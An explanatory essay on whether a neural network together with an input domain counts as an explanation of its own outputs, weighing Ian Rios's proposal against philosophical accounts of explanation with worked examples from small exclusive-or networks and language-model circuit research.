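# What Counts as an Explanation of a Neural Network

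## The proposal that a model and an input domain are an explanation

Interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. A training procedure sets these calculations through small adjustments over many examples, so its designers do not write them by hand. An engineer who has the network's files can see every number in it, run it on any input and read every intermediate result, but may still have no idea why it gives its answers.

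In early 2026 Ian Rios, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed that a neural network, taken together with the inputs in question, is already an explanation of the network. The proposal comes from the introduction to *Which Circuit is it?*, a sequence of essays about interpretability on very small networks. Rios posts the essays on the web forum LessWrong under the name unruly abstractions, and had posted four by 26 March 2026.

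### Networks and explanations

The units of a network, also called neurons, are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit's output is its activation. Training sets the weights and biases (often called just "the weights"), whereas the activations change with every input. Researchers call running the trained network "inference", which here does not mean reasoning from evidence.

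A computational graph is the network written as operations and the connections that carry values between them, with all weights filled in. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a paper on large language models (LLMs), treats it as a directed acyclic graph, which means that every connection has a direction and no path leads back to where it began. The inputs and outputs usually have a meaning that someone can state, such as the brightness of a pixel or the name of a disease, but the values computed between them usually don't, as Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*.

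A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary V. Given L tokens, it returns L lists of numbers, each containing one raw score, or logit, for every token in V. The softmax formula, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), turns a list of logits z into probabilities. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Greedy decoding generates text by always adding the token with the highest score and running the model again. Other methods draw the next token at random, according to the probabilities.

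Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. With a neural network, the explanandum may be one output (why did it mark this scan as malignant?), a pattern across many outputs, or how the network generalises to inputs it never met in training. An explanans that works for one of these may be useless for another. Much earlier work considered only single outputs. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial, uses the word "explanation" only for the features that contributed to a decision on a given example, and gives the example of a heatmap of the pixels that most supported an image's classification. The explanans in that usage is part of the input, whereas Rios means something far broader.

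### From a falling ball to a network

Rios begins with a physics example in which a ball dropped from the top of a building bounces instead of shattering. Rios's admittedly rough definition of an explanation is "a process that generates predictions from a setting to account for outcomes". The setting is the state of things at the moment of release: the height of the building, the materials of the ball and the ground, and the initial positions and velocities. The outcome is the bounce observed some seconds later. For the process, Rios uses a simple Newtonian model that ignores air resistance, and the prediction is the result of applying its equations to the setting.

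Rios gives no numbers, but we can supply some. Without air resistance, a ball dropped from height h lands at speed v = √(2gh), where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of 80 metres gives a speed of roughly 40 metres per second. Suppose the ball breaks on any impact above 30 metres per second. The model then predicts that it will break. Air resistance slows the real ball, so it lands at perhaps 25 metres per second and bounces.

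So the prediction is wrong, and in Rios's terms the model has low explainability, meaning that its predictions fit the observed outcomes badly. Rios still counts the drag-free model as an explanation, though a poor one, and would count one with better predictions as better. Rios also cautions that pairing the setting of one trial with the outcome of another is a mistake, whatever the model.

The equations could be replaced with a neural network that has learned to predict the motion of falling balls more accurately than the drag-free model does. The network takes the same setting and returns a prediction, so it can fill the role of the process. Nobody can read the laws of motion off its weights, and Rios grants that it is harder to understand than the physics. But on this account, how well an explanation fits is separate from how well people understand it, and the network fits better. Rios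 accepts it as a valid explanation of the ball.

So far, the outcome to be explained has been physical, and the network has replaced the equations as part of the explanation. In interpretability, the network's own behaviour is what needs explaining. The setting is now the input vectors, and the observed outcomes are the output vectors that the network returns when someone runs it. But the network is also the process that generates the predictions, so the predictions are those same output vectors. In the ball example, an observer could compare prediction with outcome and find that the model was wrong, but here the two are identical, so comparing them cannot reveal an error.

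Rios concludes from this that a computational graph and an input domain are enough to treat a network as an explanation. The input domain is the set of inputs over which the explanation is supposed to hold. This report calls this the model-plus-domain proposal.

### The argument in numbered steps

Rios sets the argument out in running prose. Written as premises and a conclusion, it looks like this:

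1. An explanation is a process that generates predictions from a setting to account for outcomes.
2. For a neural network, the setting is an input domain and the process is the computational graph.
3. Inference is deterministic, so the input domain and the graph together fix every output.
4. Therefore an input domain and a computational graph suffice as an explanation of the network's outputs.

Premises 1 and 2 already make the network an explanation of some kind, for the same reason that the drag-free model was one. Premise 3, determinism, guarantees that predictions from the graph are correct, because a given input always leads to the same output. It also means that nobody has to write down the outcomes, since anyone who has the domain and the graph can recompute them. If the graph could give different outputs for the same input, someone would have to record which output the explanation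 was about.

The four steps do not require a human to understand anything. Understanding comes afterwards, through what Rios calls an interpretation, a map from an explanation that is hard to understand to one that is easier. Rios's example is Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, a method that replaces parts of a language model with more readable components and then graphs the computation on a particular prompt.

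The definition's thinness serves a purpose in the sequence. Researchers often try to attribute some behaviour of a network to a circuit, which *Zoom In*, an essay in the journal Distill, describes as a subgraph of the whole computational graph. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that even for tiny networks, several circuits can pass the usual tests equally well. If the full network and each candidate circuit are all explanations in the same sense, each with a domain and a graph, researchers can ask how well a circuit stands in for the network without first deciding what makes an explanation good for people. Leaving understanding out of the definition is convenient for this comparison, but that doesn't show that the definition is true of explanation.

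In a footnote to the word "deterministic", Rios sets aside hardware failures and the limited precision of floating-point numbers, which computers round to a fixed number of digits, and defers both to a later discussion of substrates. The second essay, *How far can observation take us*, uses "substrate" to mean the layer of abstraction that an analyst holds fixed. For someone who studies weights and activations, it includes the software and the chips underneath. The later discussion comes in the third essay, *Poking and editing the circuits*, where Rios states flatly that LLM inference is not deterministic. Read literally, this contradicts premise 3 in the first essay, but the two are compatible if premise 3 is about the network as a mathematical object and the later statement is about the network as run on real machines. The footnote suggests that Rios intends this reading.

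Philosophers disagree about whether a network is a causal process or a mathematical one. Erasmus and colleagues, whose 2021 article Rios cites, describe the operations of each layer in a medical imaging network as causal processes that lead to its output. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* quotes that description and rejects it, arguing that such systems seem to be mathematical in the first place, though it grants that causal processes on a chip carry out the calculations. The word "process" in premise 1 could mean either, since in ordinary speech a ball's fall and the solving of an equation about it are both processes, but in the ball example it plainly means the equations.

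### A network that computes exclusive-or

A network small enough to run by hand makes the proposal easier to judge. Exclusive-or is the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Rios trains small networks on it: the first one in *How far can observation take us* has two hidden layers of two units each. One hidden layer is enough if somebody chooses the weights by hand:

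h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Here x1 and x2 are the inputs, h1 and h2 are the activations of the two hidden units, and y is the output. All four weights into the hidden layer are 1. The biases of the hidden units are 0 and −1, and the weights into the output are 1 and −2. With inputs of 0 and 1 there are four possible runs:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
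|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is a trace, a record of every intermediate value computed on one input. In the last row, the inputs sum to 2, the first and second hidden units output 2 and 1, and the network outputs 2 − 2·1 = 0. ReLU changes a value only in the first row, where it turns −1 into 0. Without ReLU, the network would output 2 − x1 − x2, which is correct for three of the inputs but gives 2 instead of 0 for (0, 0).

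Under the model-plus-domain proposal, the explanation of this network's behaviour is the set D = {(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)} together with the three equations. The table is not part of the explanation, because it can be worked out from D and the equations. The statement that the network computes exclusive-or is not part of it either. According to the proposal, a person who asks why the output is 0 on (1, 1) has the full answer once they have the equations and know that (1, 1) belongs to D. Most people would find it more helpful to be told that the first hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1, the second responds only when both are, and the output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are 1. In Rios's scheme, that reply is an interpretation, which is an optional addition to the explanation.

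The output here is exactly 0 or 1. Rios's trained networks instead return a logit, which counts as 0 if negative and 1 if positive. Two networks can therefore agree on every answer and have quite different logits, just as two language models can choose the same token at every step under greedy decoding while their probabilities differ. The proposal is about output vectors, so the outcomes it covers are the logits. The answers can be derived from the logits, but not vice versa.

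Even in this small case, a reader could object to the argument at several points. Premise 1 depends on the concept of explanation, and a reader who thinks that calculating y = 0 on (1, 1) is different from explaining it will reject the premise. Premise 2 depends on the input domain and the computational graph. The equations accept any pair of numbers, so D has four members only because somebody chose them. Other equations would also give the same four answers, although the premise's wording, "the" graph, implies that there is only one. Premise 3 depends on deterministic inference, which nobody would doubt for sums of small whole numbers, but rounding and hardware make it doubtful for a model with billions of weights. The word "suffice" in the conclusion makes it a claim about completeness, which involves how many of the inputs an explanation covers, how closely it matches the network on them,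 and whether it can be any length.

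## Explanation: deriving an output and explaining it

Rios's first premise treats deriving an output as a way of explaining it. Philosophers of science have long debated whether to explain something is to derive it.

### Laws, conditions and a deduction

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "to do with laws"). In their view, an explanation is an argument from true premises to the statement being explained, the explanandum. At least one premise must be a law of nature without which the deduction would fail, and the others usually describe initial conditions. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a steel bearing that moves on a flat table. The law is that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, and the initial condition is that somebody has brought a magnet close.

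A network and an input fit this form. The equations serve as the laws, the input is the initial condition, and the output follows by arithmetic. Erasmus and colleagues sketch such an argument for a network that classifies mammograms. Its premises are the architecture, every weight, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns each image to its most probable class. The conclusion is that it assigned this image to this class. If that is an explanation, so is Rios's pairing of a graph with an input domain, which supplies the same premises for many inputs at once.

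It is less clear that the weights of one network amount to a law. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes general laws as "for all" statements that are true, and not by accident. For example, "all gases expand when heated at constant pressure" is a law, but "every member of this school board is bald" might be true by coincidence. The equation h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) fits this description well, because it holds even for inputs that nobody has run. But it describes only one network, and retraining from different starting weights would give different equations. The lawfulness that Ayonrinde and Jaburi list as a virtue of explanations involves principles that hold for neural networks in general. Erasmus and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting "law-like" premises as well as laws. That seems a fair reading of the model of explanation, but it gives up one attraction of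 laws, that they connect the case at hand with many others.

### A shadow and a hex

The best-known counterexample to the deductive-nomological model, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. A 10-metre pole with the sun at 30 degrees casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres. Deriving the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines seems to explain it. But we can also derive the pole's height from the shadow, since h = s · tan θ, and nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres high. Both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, so meeting those conditions must not be enough to make a deduction an explanation.

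The same thing happens inside the exclusive-or network. Suppose someone reads off h1 = 2 and knows that the input came from D, the set of four input pairs. The inputs must then sum to 2, and (1, 1) is the only pair in D that does. This is a valid deduction from the network's equations to its input, but the first hidden unit's value of 2 doesn't explain why the input was (1, 1).

A defender of the proposal can answer that the connections in a computational graph have a direction, and that an explanation has to follow that direction. Rios's definition suggests this, since it runs from a setting to outcomes. The answer works, but a defender who gives it concedes that a good deduction is not enough for an explanation. The defender also has to say what the direction represents. On a running machine, it matches the order of events, because the chip computes h1 after it receives the input. For the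 network as a mathematical object, it reflects only which quantities someone defined in terms of which others.

A second counterexample, from Henry Kyburg and Wesley Salmon, is about relevance. A magician hexes some table salt and drops it into water, where it dissolves. We can deduce that it dissolved from the premises that all hexed salt dissolves in water and that this salt was hexed and put in water. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the hex had nothing to do with why the salt dissolved.

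Building the network version takes one extra unit:

h3 = ReLU(x1)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3

The new unit, h3, is active on two of the four inputs. Anyone who derives y from these equations has to compute h3 and multiply it by 0, so h3 is a step like any other in every derivation, even though it never changes the output.

Erasmus and colleagues reply to the hexed salt example that an explanation with an irrelevant premise is worse but still an explanation. It would stop being one only if it claimed that unhexed salt doesn't dissolve, which is false. Taken literally, the 1948 model supports this reply. They also claim that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in the way the hex is. This is harder to accept, because engineers routinely delete, or "prune", a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Pruning usually shifts the logits slightly, so the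 deleted weights, unlike h3, are not strictly idle, but many are close to it.

### What causal accounts require

Many philosophers concluded from such cases that explanation involves causes. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. The test is an intervention, which changes one variable and can affect the outcome only through that variable. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. Salt also dissolves without a hex, so the hex doesn't explain why it dissolves.

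Interventions are easy to carry out on a network. An experimenter can force one hidden unit to 0, leave the other equations alone and recompute the output:

| Unit forced to 0 | Output on (0, 0) | Output on (0, 1) | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the same as the first, so h3 is the hex. The row for h2 shows that without this unit the network would return 2 on (1, 1), so h2 is part of the reason it returns 0.

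But interventions on single units can be misleading. If we add a fourth unit, h4 = ReLU(x1), and change the output to y = h1 − 2·h2 + h3 − h4, then h3 and h4 always cancel. Forcing either one to 0 changes the outputs on (1, 0) and (1, 1), but forcing both to 0 changes nothing. Whether h3 is relevant therefore depends on what else the experimenter changes.

A computational graph meets Woodward's standard very well, because anyone who has it can work out the result of every such intervention. A table of the four inputs and their outputs would give the same answers for those inputs, but nobody could use it to find out what happens when h2 is forced to 0. Having the graph is still different from knowing the pattern of dependence. Someone with the equations still has to work out and tabulate the results of the interventions, which is most of the work for a network with billions of weights.

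On Salmon's own account, the causal-mechanical model, an explanation identifies causal processes and interactions. A causal process carries a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time, as a sound wave does. An interaction occurs where processes meet and modify one another, as when a noise-cancelling headphone adds an inverted wave to an incoming one. Erasmus and colleagues treat the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between units as interactions. That is reasonable for a network running on a chip, where the value of h1 stays in memory until a circuit reads it and combines it with another value. But an equation has no location, so it cannot carry a mark from one place to another. Salmon's account therefore suits the physical computation, including the hardware that Rios sets aside, much better than it suits the graph.

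The new mechanists, including Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden, Carl Craver and William Bechtel, hold that we explain a phenomenon by showing how organised parts and their activities produce it. In protein synthesis, the parts include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and one activity is the RNA binding to the ribosome, which starts the process. In a network, the parts are units and layers, the activities are weighting signals, adding them and passing on the result, and the process runs from an input to an output.

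A mechanist also has to choose a level of detail. One could describe the mammogram classifier as a single box, as a network of units, or as electrical circuits. Mechanists usually stop at the level their discipline treats as unproblematic. Erasmus and colleagues stop at the units, and would describe the hardware only if there were some sign that the classifications depended on it.

### Explainable but not understood

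The mammogram classifier in Erasmus and colleagues' article was built by researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital. It has 18 layers, was trained on 41,479 images, and sorts breast tissue into four grades of density. Its grades matched expert assessments 77 per cent of the time in testing and 90 per cent of the time in the clinic. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the network is as explainable as the steel bearing, though many researchers would say it is too complex to explain. It fits the deductive-nomological, causal-mechanical and new mechanist accounts, as well as a fourth, Hempel's inductive-statistical model, in which laws make the outcome probable instead of certain.

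They argue that if an outcome x follows from a law L and some observations E, it also follows from E and a long list of laws, L1 to Ln, that together entail L. Whatever made the first derivation an explanation is still present in the second, however hard the second is to read. Likewise, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Their conclusion, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that added complexity doesn't make a phenomenon any less explainable. They admit that they must therefore count many bad explanations as explanations.

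Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity can destroy understanding. Most philosophers who write about understanding agree that it requires an explanation and something further from the person, such as a grasp of that explanation. Being able to explain something is therefore necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. Erasmus and colleagues propose interpretation as the remedy, in essentially Rios's sense of the word.

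They also sort interpretations into kinds. A local interpretation covers only part of what the original explained. If we leave out the input (1, 1), the exclusive-or network computes y = x1 + x2, which is far simpler than its full equations and correct on the three remaining inputs. An approximate interpretation replaces the network with a similar but more readable function. The best approximation to exclusive-or of the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c, by squared error over the four inputs, is y = 0.5, which is very easy to understand but wrong by 0.5 on every input.

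The indefeasibility thesis depends on which accounts of explanation one considers. Erasmus and colleagues survey four, but leave out accounts in which an explanation unifies facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns of argument. *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (Prasetya 2022) discusses such explanations in a reply. If unifying is what makes an argument explanatory, replacing one law with a thousand special cases could make the argument no longer explanatory, even though every conclusion still followed.

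A more direct conflict comes from within the mechanist tradition. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want explanations to describe a network's functional organisation, meaning how its relevant parts work together to produce its behaviour. By this they mean the structure that forms during training without anyone designing it, as opposed to the number of layers or the connections between units, which programmers choose beforehand.

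One example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap would show that the label mattered, but not why the model relied on it. CLIP's weights already entailed the answer "phone" for that image, but the mistake became easy to explain and predict only once the researchers discovered units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

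Their other main example is a study in the journal Distill of how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers grouped the units in the early layers by what those units responded to, and traced the connections back towards the input. They found that simple edge detectors feed into line detectors, and that later units combine lines and early curves into curves. They also tested the units on artificial shapes, to check that they weren't just recognising a few familiar curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same design, and the new network responded much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

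Erasmus and colleagues could say that this is all interpretation of an explanation that already existed, in which case the two sides might disagree only about terminology. I don't think that is quite right. Mechanists ask for the parts that bring the phenomenon about, and a complete list of units mixes these with parts that do nothing, as h3 shows. Which parts do nothing is a fact about the network and, unlike understanding, doesn't vary with the reader. So explanation includes at least relevance, which the raw graph doesn't identify, even if we leave human understanding out of the definition, as Rios wants to.

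In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner warn against a different mistake, which they call the re-description fallacy. It is the argument that a system cannot have some capacity because we can describe its operations in simpler terms, as "just" matrix multiplication or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it consists of hammers that hit strings. In the small network, an example would be saying that h2 cannot detect when both inputs are 1 because it only adds two numbers, subtracts 1 and removes negative values. On D, h2 detects this by performing those operations. Rios's proposal doesn't commit the fallacy, because it allows interpretations and so leaves room for describing h2 as a detector. But someone who took "suffice" to mean that there was nothing more to find out would be close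 to committing it.

### The trace as a proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal explanations inside networks. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network and not the software around it. For a language model, it should explain the next-token probabilities, not how a token is picked from them. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that really exist. Saying that the aether knocked a pen off a desk fails this condition because there is no aether. It must be causal-mechanistic, going step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning a test could show it to be wrong.

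The third condition is stricter than anything in Hempel and Oppenheim. "This rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" is a good deductive-nomological explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not accept it as causal-mechanistic. A causal-mechanistic explanation has to include the fact that the atoms vibrate more strongly when heated and so are further apart on average.

They also discuss an idea very close to Rios's proposal. They call the trace of a network f's computation on an input x the "straightforward explanation" of its output y, and point out that the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Every network has such an explanation for every input, but they add that these are typically not good explanations, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. So they agree with Rios that the bare computation is an explanation, but they think the interesting work starts after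 it.

The trace easily meets the first three conditions. It concerns only the model, its weights and activations really exist, and it leaves out no step. Falsifiability is harder to meet, because if the trace is a proof and the arithmetic is correct, no test could show that f(x) differs from y.

The most obvious objection to letting a network explain itself is that such an explanation cannot be wrong. Some philosophers accept this. In the ontic conception, explanations are things in the world, not descriptions of them, and Craver writes that they are neither right nor wrong: "They just are." Erasmus and colleagues reject this view, even though it would establish their conclusion without further argument, because they are concerned with explanations that people give to one another. If a network's mere existence made it explainable, they argue, that would have no bearing on what people want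 when they call for explainable AI. A list of weights can at least be false if somebody copies out the wrong file, but that isn't the sort of error people worry about.

A better reply is that an explanation can be wrong once it interprets the computation. If h2 detected whether x2 is 1, for example, it would be active on (0, 1), but the trace gives h2 = 0, so that interpretation is false. Larger cases are harder to settle. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two research teams studying the same algorithmic task produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other. At least one must be wrong, but a full list of the weights does not by itself show which.

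An interpretation can be wrong about the outputs or about the steps that lead to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness, and agreement in the intermediate activations as well explanatory faithfulness. On the four inputs, the formula |x1 − x2| gives exactly the outputs of the exclusive-or network, so it is behaviourally faithful. But the network never subtracts one input from the other. It adds them, so as an account of how the network gets its answer, the formula is wrong. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that there is a single internal explanation for interpretations to match, which is open to dispute.)

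I think this reply succeeds, but it has a drawback. If the graph cannot be wrong and interpretations can, then everything we might discover is in the interpretations. The graph is useful for checking them, and Rios needs it in that role to compare circuits with the full network, but calling the graph an explanation teaches us nothing new about the network.

### One output, generalisation and training

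How much the proposal explains also depends on what is being explained. So far that has mostly been a single output. The proposal is strongest here because the graph and the input entail the output, and interventions can show which units the output depended on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead want to explain how a network generalises, or how it uses regularities in its training data to deal with inputs it has not seen. A graph and an input domain entail the network's output on every unseen input in the domain, but they do not entail that any of those outputs is right, because they do not include the right answers. They also do not include a record of which inputs the network saw in training. Someone who added the answers and the record could calculate how often the network is right on new inputs, but would still not know why that percentage was high or low.

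Suppose that a network is trained on exclusive-or with only the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and learns to compute y = x1 + x2. It is right on all three, but on (1, 1) it returns 2. Its equations entail that output, but an explanation of why it failed to generalise has to mention that (1, 1) was missing from its training data, so nothing in training counted against simple addition. Erasmus and colleagues in effect agree. To explain the mammogram classifier's accuracy, as opposed to one of its classifications, they use the inductive-statistical model and cite the training procedure and the data.

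We can also ask why training produced these weights and not others. The graph can't answer this, since the weights are now what we want to explain. The explanation has to include the training data and their order, the measure of error that training reduces, the rule for adjusting the weights, and their random starting values. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through the properties that result, and conjecture that the same may be true of brains.

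If that is right, it casts doubt on premise 1. The training recipe (the code, the data and the starting values) determines the weights, at least if training is repeatable, and the weights and an input determine the output. So the recipe plus an input also generates the prediction, and counts as an explanation by Rios's definition. Nothing in the definition favours the graph over the recipe. A doctor who asks why the network called a scan malignant probably wants neither, but someone who wants to stop the next version from making the same mistake may well need the recipe.

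### Explanations without causes

Some explanations of networks cite neither a trace nor a cause. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, defends explanations that cite topological properties, which are patterns of connection in a network or features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Rabiza adopts a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. It requires that something has a topological property F, that something (often the same thing) has an empirical property G, and that G would have been different if F had been different. Citing F must also answer the question of why G holds.

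The simplest example, which Rabiza takes from a 2014 essay by Chris Olah, is a network that has to separate two classes of numbers. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3. Class B consists of two intervals, one on each side of A, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with a single hidden unit cannot separate them. With the usual S-shaped activation function, the unit's output either always rises or always falls as the input grows, so any threshold on it cuts the number line at one point, and separating A from B takes two cuts. Two hidden units are enough. One switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a number belongs to A if only the first is on.

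The fact to be explained here is that the one-unit network fails. The explanation doesn't need to list the network's weights, because every choice of weights fails. Traces of a failed network would show it getting particular numbers wrong, but nobody could tell from them whether more training might help.

Rabiza writes that with two or more units the network *would* classify the data accurately, but the second unit only makes this possible, since training could still fail. Rabiza also infers that datasets of n dimensions cannot be classified without n + 1 hidden units. That holds for data like these, where one class surrounds the other, but many datasets need fewer. The failure with one unit also depends on the activation function. A single unit that squares its input would separate the classes, since x² is at most 1/9 for class A and at least 4/9 for class B.

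Rabiza acknowledges that many methods that use topology on real networks show only correlations. For example, researchers mapped a text classifier's predictions and found that documents about atheism and religion formed scattered, overlapping clusters, and that the classifier often confused the two. They didn't change the clusters to see whether the errors changed, so Rabiza does not count the result as a topological explanation. Some methods for networks that take graphs as input do better, because they delete connections from the input graph and check whether the prediction changes. That is the kind of intervention Woodward asks for, which raises the question of how non-causal these explanations are.

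The mathematical cases are clearer, and exclusive-or provides one. The hand-built network needed two hidden units because a single ReLU unit between the inputs and the output can't compute exclusive-or. With one unit, the output could only rise, or only fall, as the weighted sum s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b increased. To compute exclusive-or, s would have to be on one side of some threshold for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and on the other side for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is impossible because s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1), whatever the weights. Deriving the hand-built network's outputs from its three equations shows that two hidden units are enough, but it doesn't show that one is too few, which is a fact about every network with a single such unit between the inputs and the output.

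## Input domain: the inputs an explanation covers

A single ReLU unit between the inputs and the output cannot compute exclusive-or on all four input pairs. Without (1, 1), one unit, ReLU(x1 + x2), is enough. Even an impossibility result can therefore depend on the input domain, which Rios's second premise presupposes.

### What a domain is

Let X be the set of all inputs a network f can accept. An input domain is a subset D of X. An explanation that predicts the outputs with some function g holds over D if g(x) = f(x) for every x in D. A single input in D on which g and f differ refutes the explanation, while inputs outside D don't affect whether it holds over D.

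Researchers often use a training distribution or a test set instead of a precisely defined domain D. A training distribution gives the probability of meeting each input, but it doesn't determine which inputs the explanation covers. For example, if a network is trained on the four exclusive-or inputs with a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added, every pair of real numbers has some chance of occurring, so defining D as every input the network could have met in training would make it the whole plane. A test set is a finite sample, so success on 200 test prompts supports a claim about D but doesn't establish it. A good average can also hide complete failure on a rare kind of input.

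A task description such as "add two numbers" defines the right answers but leaves the inputs vague. It doesn't specify how many digits the numbers have or whether they are written as words or numerals. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that circuit researchers use a data set of examples to represent a task instead of specifying it formally.

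A network's computational graph is accurate on every input domain, so the choice of domain matters only when someone replaces the graph with something smaller, such as a circuit, a formula or a description of what one unit detects.

### Domains for a language model

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them at a time. It therefore has about 10 to the power 4,814 possible inputs, nearly all of them gibberish. This domain is finite, but nobody could run the model on more than a tiny fraction of it, so a claim about all of it would need a proof.

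The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. An experimenter can skip that step and supply any numbers directly, which gives a larger domain than token sequences do. A full-length input then has 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 coordinates. If these are real numbers, the domain is infinite, and actual texts are isolated points in it. Some methods also use points that aren't texts. For example, integrated gradients, a common way of scoring a network's connections, averages slopes along a straight line between two inputs, and most points on that line don't correspond to any text.

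Most circuit research uses a much smaller domain, the prompts that fit a template. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A template with 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects yields 100 × 99 × 20 × 20 = 3,960,000 prompts. The rule "return the name that occurs once" is correct on all of them, but it gives no answer for a sentence in which both names occur twice.

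### A rival network for exclusive-or

The hand-built network from earlier adds its inputs: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. A rival network subtracts them, which turns the formula |x1 − x2| from earlier into a network of its own:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Input | Hand-built network | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
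| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The networks agree on all four binary inputs and differ at (2, 0), where neither is wrong because exclusive-or isn't defined for the number 2. They also agree at every point on the edges of the square whose corners are the four inputs, but at no point inside it. Someone could test a million points along the edges and miss a difference that one point in the middle would reveal, so the size of a domain is a poor guide to how useful it is for telling networks apart.

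Matching outputs on D rule out every mechanism that gives a different output somewhere in D, but they cannot distinguish among the mechanisms that remain. An experimenter can tell these apart without new inputs by also recording the hidden units. On (1, 1), for example, the hand-built network's hidden units have the values 2 and 1, while both of the rival's are 0.

Sometimes the only way to tell two networks apart is to look inside them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two noisy networks, one with loops and one a simple chain. For every input, the two networks have the same output probabilities at the moment the experimenter reads them, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that moment can distinguish them. They calculate that also recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network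 after about 17 trials.

Trained networks can also behave the same way through different mechanisms. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100 per cent accurate. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

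### Scenarios A and B

In the second essay of the sequence, Rios tries to choose between circuits by their outputs alone. The network is the trained one mentioned earlier, with four hidden units and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Rios specifies a subcircuit by choosing which units, and which connections between them, to keep. With so few units, Rios can try every combination.

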